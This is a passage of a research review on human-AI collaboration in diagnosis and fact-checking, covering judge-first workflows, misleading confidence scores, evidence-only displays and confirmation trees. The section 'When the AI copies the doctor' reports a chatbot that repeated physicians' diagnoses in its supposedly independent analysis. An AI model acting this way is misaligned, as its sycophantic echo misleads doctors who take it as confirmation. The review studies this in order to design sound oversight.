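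The paper reports the AI's score when working alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and 89.5% in the discussion, all for the same 30 answers. The 87% is the mean and the 89.5% is the median. The abstract's 90% appears to be the median rounded up. The physicians' scores are means, so the fair comparison is with the AI's 87%, which is only two points above the AI-first group's score.

Unlike the radiologists, these physicians did not mind answering first. At least 95% of each group said they would use the system in their daily work, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI more than most. Human-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds, and statistically significant, when the researchers excluded six human-first physicians who had not always followed the procedure, but excluding people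 afterwards makes the comparison less reliable.

### When the AI copies the doctor

The chatbot in the human-first group received the doctor's answers together with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that it did not seem to do so, and the team checked a sample of 29 cases from each group.

In 48% of the human-first cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list of five. To find out how often this would happen by coincidence, the team compared the human-first doctors' diagnoses with lists the AI had produced for the AI-first group without seeing any doctor's answers. All three matched in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of human-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

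The team did not plan this analysis in advance. It covered only two of the six written cases and used another AI model to determine which diagnoses matched. But the difference for diagnoses, 14 cases out of 29 against one, is too large to dismiss as chance.

Everett and colleagues relate the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Whatever the cause, telling the model to ignore the doctor's answers did not make its analysis independent.

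A doctor who sees their own diagnoses in the AI's list is likely to treat this as confirmation, even if the AI has only repeated them. The doctor may also miss an alternative that the AI would have suggested on its own. This may have contributed to the human-first group's lower scores on the final diagnosis, but the trial was not designed to test that.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) likewise concludes that a doctor's views can make an AI's advice better or worse. The paper includes instructions for a chatbot to ask doctors whether they want to share their assessment before it begins its "independent analysis". Doctors who do so may not get the independent analysis they hoped for.

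*Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which the pooled views of several clinicians helped AI models rank possible diagnoses. An AI that has read the doctors' views may therefore give a better answer, but that answer is a poor check on those views.

The doctor and the AI therefore each have to reach a diagnosis without seeing the other's. A hospital could run the AI on the case alone and withhold its answer until the doctor has recorded theirs. It could then compare the two in a separate step, much as Dutch fingerprint examiners compare their findings only after working separately. The hospital would also have to remove earlier opinions from the patient's notes, because a referral letter that names a suspected disease can influence both the AI and the doctor.

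### Pathologists under time pressure

A doctor in a hurry may have little time to form a first opinion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The experiment measured how far the AI's estimate shifted people from their own earlier one, but it did not compare judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after.

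In a statistical model of the second estimates, the person's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because a careful second look would have moved someone with a poor first estimate towards a good AI estimate even if they hadn't seen it.

Giving an adviser nearly half the weight can be sensible, and the AI helped on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But people also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, though less strongly.

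Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, people's estimates crossed the threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Although the AI made estimates more accurate on average, these changes introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 67 changes may have been ordinary variation.

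People abandoned correct answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but these averages come from very few cases. A countdown is also a crude imitation of a heavy caseload. Even so, people gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, which suggests that a hospital should protect time for a first judgement if it wants that judgement to influence the diagnosis.

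### Reluctance to revise a recorded answer

The pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier. The human-first radiologists saw the AI's output right after recording their own answers, and they rarely deferred to it. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an answer doctors have just recorded may itself anchor their judgment. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why doctors might keep their first answer, including the effort of reopening a finished task and the discomfort of reversing a decision.

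In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms, then reread them four weeks later while seeing an AI's output and their own first answers. They changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings, although their first answers had differed from an expert panel's in more than half. Of these changes, 131 moved the category closer to the experts' and 80 moved it further away.

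Residents changed 3.6% of the readings in which they had been most confident, but about a quarter of those in which they had given one of the two lowest confidence ratings. Across all readings, confidence rose in 17% and fell in 3%. When only their confidence changed, residents said in most cases that they had trusted the AI over their initial judgement. No group reread the images without AI, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the AI and how much from a second look.

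Doctors sometimes readily change their answers after seeing the AI's. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and could change their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. In the Everett trial, 14 human-first physicians did not discuss the case with the chatbot, but all of them changed something after reading its analysis.

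The type of change a doctor has to make may matter as much as the reasons a chatbot gives. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. The problems in their original plans were mostly missing tests, treatments or safety checks, so they could improve the plans without withdrawing anything. The veterinary radiologists also found it easier to add than to withdraw.

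Doctors can disregard good AI advice even when they haven't already recorded their own answer. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI correctly identified every severe case of this heart-valve disease, in a set of cases of which cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6%. The cardiologists' reporting patterns remained similar when they had the AI's help, particularly among the most experienced. A hospital that started showing doctors the AI's answer first, to get them to use more of its good advice, might therefore gain less than it hoped.

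### What judging first buys and costs

The drawback is clearest in a trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave 97 doctors difficult kidney cases and randomly assigned 53 of them to receive a suggestion from GPT-5 after answering. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Doctors with AI ended with 57.5% correct, better than the 37.2% of doctors without it but well below GPT-5's 77.1%.

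Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect AI suggestion. The reported percentages imply that the 69 were all of the correct first answers, including those where the AI was also right. The doctors may therefore have seen far fewer than 69 misleading suggestions, which would make the result weaker evidence that answering first protects against copying errors. The trial also had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how many errors doctors would have copied, or how much good advice they would have accepted, in that order.

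In the same trial, doctors who were due to receive an AI suggestion got only 25.4% of cases right before seeing it, compared with 37.2% among doctors working without AI, though the groups had similar backgrounds. This may be because doctors put less effort into an answer they expect to revise, in which case the first judgement is independent but careless. A hospital could check for this by occasionally withholding the AI's answer altogether.

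Other comparisons of the two orders are hard to interpret. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists judged first and residents used the AI throughout, so the effect of order can't be separated from that of training. The specialists still sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for an incorrect AI suggestion, so judging first does not fully prevent over-reliance. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. Such an overall result can hide a benefit on the cases the AI gets wrong, as it did for the veterinary radiologists.

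There is therefore less evidence for the benefits of judging first than for its drawbacks. Doctors who answer first probably copy fewer of the AI's errors, but they also leave many of their own uncorrected. Whether they do better overall depends on how accurate the AI is. Fogliato and colleagues propose keeping the AI-first order but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion. Either step could also follow a human-first reading, so that the doctor would have to address the disagreement before keeping the first answer.

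## Fact-checkers shown evidence without the AI's verdict

Doctors who answer first form that answer without the AI's help. Fact-checkers can get help without seeing the AI's verdict, because much of their work is finding sources. The AI can find the sources, and the fact-checkers then decide whether those sources support the claim.

### How confidence scores and rationales can mislead

Designers show confidence scores and rationales to help reviewers spot the AI's mistakes. A low score is meant as a warning, and a weak argument may reveal an error. Scores and rationales can only help if they look different when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

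Suppose an AI gives 100 answers a confidence score of 90% and is right about 90 of them, so the score is accurate. A reviewer who sees the score has good reason to lean towards the AI's answer. But the ten wrong answers also have a score of 90%, so the reviewer leans towards them just as strongly. The reviewer may make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of the remaining ones will be the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also raises the possibility that people's own confidence moves towards the AI's displayed score. If their accuracy stays the same, their confidence may then become a worse guide to whether they are right.

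An AI writes a rationale to support whatever answer it has reached, even a wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw an explanation after the AI's prediction, but their accuracy did not improve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

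Some explanations do help. In the 2024 study, people were less confident in answers when the explanation began with an admission of uncertainty. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%. A fluent argument mainly gives readers another reason to agree unless it cites a fact they can check.

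### The Google DeepMind experiment

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI fact-check help people. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked in five steps:

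1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for information about each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotes from the search results as evidence.
4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

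The experiment divided online workers into ten groups. One saw nothing from the AI. Eight saw different combinations of its search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last saw two complete fact-checks without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Participants could also search the web themselves, and those who saw AI output were warned that it might be misleading.

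The main results cover the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less, which the team wanted people to judge. The AI was right about 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy, all 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
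| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not remove this over-reliance, and showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused it to a significant degree.

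Showing fact-checkers the evidence without the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This may be partly because an AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if it finds the right population figure but misreads the year, a person who sees only the source can still get the answer right.

Evidence was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, but it was one of nine that the team compared with no help. Its p-value was 0.023, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.006. The verdict on its own did not cause significant over-reliance, but that is weak evidence that it is safe. Among the displays without significant over-reliance, the largest estimated effect was almost the same size as the effect of a verdict with a confidence score, which was significant.

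The two opposing fact-checks prevented over-reliance, but they also did not help when the AI's usual verdict was right. People may have ignored them. The pair had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the over-reliance. In another test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

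Every display made people slower than those without help. People took longest with search results alone, and were still much slower when the selected evidence was added, perhaps because they followed the links.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The 280 sentences come from a procedure that Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridization. The AI's verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge the remaining sentences. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. The majority vote of unaided people, with about five ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, the people's vote was right about 71% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

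The AI's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences works out at about 92.4%. If people judge only the uncertain ones, overall accuracy is therefore

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71% = 89.3%

where 0.854 and 0.146 are the shares of sentences above and below the threshold. When people judged the uncertain sentences with the AI's evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were above the threshold, where nobody would check them. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

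The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may also overstate what evidence adds, because the team had opened the 91.3% run to people who had already practised the task in order to collect enough ratings. A later round made a fairer comparison, with more experienced raters in every group. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with everything from search results to the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. With routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display.

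The team chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the procedure look better than it is. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, set their thresholds on separate data. They used questions from several fields and a different model, GPT-5-mini. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

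One reason was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have gained little more than that. Another was that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On tests of whether an AI was being deceptive, that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Routing therefore depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy, which a team has to measure for each task and which may not hold where oversight matters most.

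### Passages compared with explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already compared evidence with explanations on harder claims. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which was based on the same passages and included its verdict. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

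| What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), so a team that looked only at the average would probably choose the explanations, which took less than half the time. Adding passages to an explanation did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Showing explanations for both sides reduced it, but people then did worse when ChatGPT's verdict was right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims, sometimes by inventing a fact. With only 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

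The experiments by Si and Jain suggest that showing evidence alone is better when the AI is wrong fairly often. In both, some people saw an explanation with a verdict, either alongside the evidence or in place of it. They did 7 or 8 percentage points better than people who saw only evidence when the AI was right, but about 19 points worse when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, showing the verdict would improve overall accuracy once the AI was right more than roughly 70% to 74% of the time. This helps to explain why evidence alone did best on the 280 uncertain sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. With a much more accurate AI, showing everything can be best.

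Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the same kinds of help for people checking facts that an AI had extracted from a document. Their 162 participants judged answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw three passages from it, and a third saw an AI's explanation.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
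|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 25 |

The two middle columns are rough calculations from the published acceptance and accuracy rates. People with explanations missed more than half of the errors, while people with passages rejected more of the right answers. These opposite mistakes partly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Passages saved time here because the alternative was a whole article. But for answers that combined several facts, people with the full article tended to be the most accurate, perhaps because the three passages left something out.

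The study's design probably made explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. An AI instructed to check the answers might have misled people less.

Explanations also did less harm in *Show me the evidence*, an experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026). All 208 participants saw an AI's verdict and certainty for eight claims, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. These differences could be due to chance. But participants could easily avoid deciding by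 choosing more research, an option that people judging a claim true or false did not have.

Explanations did reduce how much evidence people opened. Without an explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. A team that relies on people reading the evidence should therefore put it on the screen, since few may follow a link to it.

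### Less direct advice for sepsis

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested vaguer AI advice, rather than hidden advice, with 228 American critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI used the records of similar patients to estimate the risk of death under different treatments.

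The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either the treatment with the lowest estimated risk, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They expected the less direct formats to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. Each physician treated four to six complex cases on paper, one of them without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if they had rated it highest for that case.

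| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format led to significantly different results from working without AI, so the study does not show that the recommendation improved treatment.

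The doctors with a single recommendation chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided doctors did, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, for example one with the same amount of fluid but a different decision about vasopressors. These neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further from the advice. A fact-checker who has to call a sentence accurate or inaccurate cannot partly follow the AI's advice in this way.

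All three formats also gave doctors conclusions. Even a list of treatments to avoid is a judgement by the AI, and it leaves the doctor to work out what to do instead. In written comments, 23 physicians said they would rather be shown what to do. The study gives reason to doubt that less direct advice is always safer, but it did not test showing doctors only the underlying evidence.

### The AI still chooses the evidence

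A reviewer who sees only the AI's evidence still depends on its search, so a source that the AI missed can mislead them both.

Si and colleagues could measure the problem because they knew which Wikipedia sentences were needed to check each claim. The ten passages included all of those sentences for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right about 80.4% of those claims, but only 67.6% of the others. People who saw the passages were also much less accurate when a needed sentence was missing.

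An AI's expected answer can also affect what evidence it finds. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a system that writes hypothetical documents about a claim before it retrieves real evidence. In one example, the researchers ran a version steered towards the claim, one steered against it and a neutral one. The top three pieces of evidence were mostly the same in each version, but those further down the list differed more, and so did the verdicts. Irons and colleagues selected passages by their similarity to the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This could favour passages that seemed to support the answer.

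The DeepMind team took the displayed evidence from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict. The quotes were genuine, but the AI may have selected them because they supported that verdict, and a reader could perhaps guess the verdict from them. Participants could also search for themselves, which may be one reason the evidence did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

Professional fact-checkers want automated explanations to include what is uncertain or missing, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). But an AI cannot reliably list sources it never found. A team could instead have reviewers run at least one search of their own before they open the AI's evidence, and record what they would expect to find if the claim were false. This would use up some of the time the AI's search saved, so a team might require it only for a random sample of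 claims and for claims where a mistake would be serious.

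## Separate human and AI judgments, with a second person to break ties

When a fact-checker sees the AI's evidence but not its verdict, the AI's verdict goes unused. A team could compare it with the fact-checker's, but someone would have to settle disagreements. When the AI acts as an adviser, the person it has just contradicted settles them, whereas the hybrid confirmation tree leaves them to a second person. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues proposed this method in a 2023 conference paper, *Confirmation trees*, and Berger and colleagues later compared it with using AI as an adviser.

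### How the tree works

1. A person and an AI judge the same case, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and this second person's answer is final.

On a yes-or-no question, the second person must agree with either the first person or the AI, so at least one human has always chosen the final answer and can be held responsible for it. People in this arrangement only have to solve the case, while a person with an AI adviser also has to recognise when the AI has solved it better.

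### The accuracy of the two arrangements

Let p be the share of cases a person gets right alone and m the share the AI gets right. Suppose that everyone is equally accurate and that all errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways: the first person and the AI are both right, or only the first person is right and the second agrees, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. Adding up their probabilities gives

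accuracy of the tree = pm + p(1−m)p + (1−p)mp

The formula for AI as adviser needs two more quantities. When the AI's advice conflicts with a person's own answer, let a be the share of right advice the person adopts and b the share of wrong advice. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

accuracy with an adviser = pm + p(1−m)(1−b) + (1−p)ma

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. People adopt 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, the average rates Berger and colleagues found.

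| First answers | Share of cases | Ends up right with the tree | Ends up right with an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 82.6% | 75.4% |

The tree's advantage comes from the third row. When the AI is right, a second person who hasn't seen its answer agrees with it 70% of the time, but people who have already disagreed with the AI adopt its right answer only 34% of the time. The tree does slightly worse in the second row. People who see the AI's advice could match the tree if they adopted about 64% of its right advice while still adopting only 20% of its wrong advice.

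The tree needs a second person in 38% of these cases, or 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote of three people, with the third judging only if the first two disagree, would need 2.42 people per case and be right 78.4% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), compares the tree with such a vote in six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six.

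If the AI gives probabilities, a team can also choose which errors to risk. In cancer screening, the team could lower the probability at which the AI's answer counts as "cancer". A second reader would then see more of the cancers, but also more healthy patients.

### The test on ten datasets

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with using AI as an adviser, drawing on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out the answer the tree would have produced. They then compared these answers with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

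| Task | When advised people had first answered unaided | Tree's advantage, in points | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | Just before the advice | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | Just before the advice | 4.7* | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | Just before the advice | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | In an earlier phase | 3.3 | 33% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | At least two weeks earlier | 2.2 | 20% |
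| Colonoscopy, non-experts | At least two weeks earlier | 1.1* | 25% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Never | 6.6 | 49% |
| True or false headlines | Never | 3.0* | 48% |
| Tone of book reviews | Never | 2.2 | 22% |
| Tone of beer reviews | Never | 0.3* | 30% |

An asterisk marks an advantage whose 95% interval includes zero. The tree did better in all ten datasets, but in four the difference could be due to chance.

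The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with an interval of 3.73 to 5.27. Pooling weights every case roughly equally, and more than half of the cases were predictions of rearrest, where the tree did unusually well. The simple average of the ten advantages, 3.4 points, is a better guide to what a team might gain on a new task.

Berger and colleagues give two reasons for the poorer results with an adviser. People took too little advice overall, and they were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong. Which reason mattered more depended on the task. The AI that judged hotel reviews was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. People judging book reviews were already right 88% of the time, and would have had to become much better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

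A model based on these two abilities correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. However, the researchers estimated the abilities from the same decisions that the model was meant to predict, which makes the result less impressive.

### Advice with explanations

Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions with another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues report that the tree did better than 11 of these, about as well as two and worse than three.

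In three of those 11, however, people saw an explanation, such as highlighted words, but not the AI's answer. The tree did better than eight of the 13 versions that did show the answer. Only one of those eight advantages, from the larger skin cancer dataset, had an interval that excluded zero. In that dataset, dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

The tree's three losses all came from the hotel reviews. The largest, 6 points, came when people saw the AI's answer together with a statement of how accurate it was. Unaided people did little better than chance on these reviews, so a second person was a poor judge of which answer was right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tree beats plain advice, but much weaker evidence that it beats well-presented advice.

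### Who should break the ties

In five of the studies, the same people judged cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could divide people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The tree beat AI advice by 8 points when the first person was in the bottom third, 3.2 points in the middle third and 1.9 in the top third. The second person's skill mattered even more, as the following differences from AI advice show.

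| First person | Second person in bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle third | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Top third | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

When the tie-breaker was weak, people of every skill level would have done better with ordinary AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest that junior staff judge first and senior staff handle only the disagreements, which are a minority of cases.

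The figures for strong tie-breakers are probably too optimistic. The researchers ranked people by the same answers they then used to score the tree, so some of the top third had been lucky on those cases. In several of the studies, each person judged only a couple of dozen cases or fewer, so luck could strongly affect the rankings. A hospital would have to choose its tie-breakers by their past results, so it could expect a smaller gain.

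### When the AI is wrong

The tree was more accurate overall, but much less accurate than people when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it was 12 points less accurate than people who had the AI's advice and 17 points less accurate than people who didn't. When the AI was right, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice and 16 points more accurate than people without it.

The AI was right about 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the same differences held for other AI systems, the tree would be more accurate than using the AI as an adviser whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. This comparison treats all errors as equally important, but the tree catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, which matters to an organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch them.

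Some of this loss would occur even if errors were independent, because the rules of the tree count the AI's answer as a vote even when it hasn't influenced anyone. When the AI is wrong, the first person must be right to create a disagreement, and the second must be right to settle it correctly. If each is right 70% of the time, independently, both are right only 49% of the time.

The loss is worse because human and AI errors have common causes. Tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47% when it was wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, those two rates would be equal. The first judgements show a similar pattern, since the published shares of disagreements imply that unaided people were right on roughly 73% of the cases the AI got right, but only 57% of those it got wrong. For example, a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma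 can mislead an AI and two dermatologists because all three judge the same image.

To see the effect in the worked example, suppose people are still right 70% of the time overall, but are right on 75% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: person alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Independent errors: adviser | 80.2% | 56% | 75.4% |
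| Independent errors: tree | 91% | 49% | 82.6% |
| Common causes: person alone | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Common causes: adviser | 83.5% | 40% | 74.8% |
| Common causes: tree | 93.8% | 25% | 80% |

The tree is still more accurate overall, but it now corrects only a quarter of the AI's errors. Its accuracy falls by 2.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser arrangement. The first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer in 10% of all cases, up from 6%, and no second person sees those cases. A team could find some of them by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second person.

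The companion paper measured these dependencies with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In all six datasets, people agreed with each other and with the AI more often than chance would predict. In five of the six, they agreed more with each other than with the AI. An AI can therefore be a more independent second judge than another person, though its errors still overlap with human ones.

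In the colonoscopy and headline studies, the researchers counted it as an error when the AI gave no definite answer, which may exaggerate the tree's losses in three datasets. The AI was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, for example. When the AI was unsure and the first person was wrong, the simulation apparently treated the two as agreeing on a wrong answer, but a real team would more likely ask a second person.

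### How fair the comparison was

Doctors who have just recorded an answer are often reluctant to change it, so a human-first workflow can make AI advice look less useful than it might be. In three of the ten datasets, people answered immediately before seeing the advice. The tree's advantage averaged 5.0 points in those three and 2.7 in the other seven. Reluctance to revise would produce this gap, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the largest advantage was in the hotel reviews, where people who received advice had not answered beforehand.

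The rearrest study, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), tested the effect of order more directly. It randomly assigned people to answer before seeing the AI's estimate or to see it from the start. There was no sign that people who saw the estimate from the start anchored on it, and accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups. Answering first is therefore unlikely to explain the low uptake of advice in the largest dataset.

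A likelier explanation is the form of the advice. The AI displayed only a probability of rearrest, while people gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. They moved their probabilities substantially towards the AI's but rarely changed their yes or no, which is the only answer Berger and colleagues used. Many people predicted rearrest even when they put its probability well below 50%. With a cut-off of 50%, an AI estimate of 40% counts as a "no", so a person who saw it and kept a "yes" appears to have rejected the advice, but may not have seen any conflict. The tree's advantage might have been smaller if the AI had given a plain yes or no.

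The colonoscopy study shows how well advice can work. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose growths in 504 video clips, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. By the second session, about two thirds of their earlier disagreements with the AI had disappeared. Some might have disappeared without any advice, but the share is far above the 34% average for adopting correct advice.

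The AI's diagnosis could change from one frame of the video to the next, and the doctors treated such changes as a sign of uncertainty. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% if it seemed very unsure. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. The tree was only 1 or 2 points better than this kind of advice.

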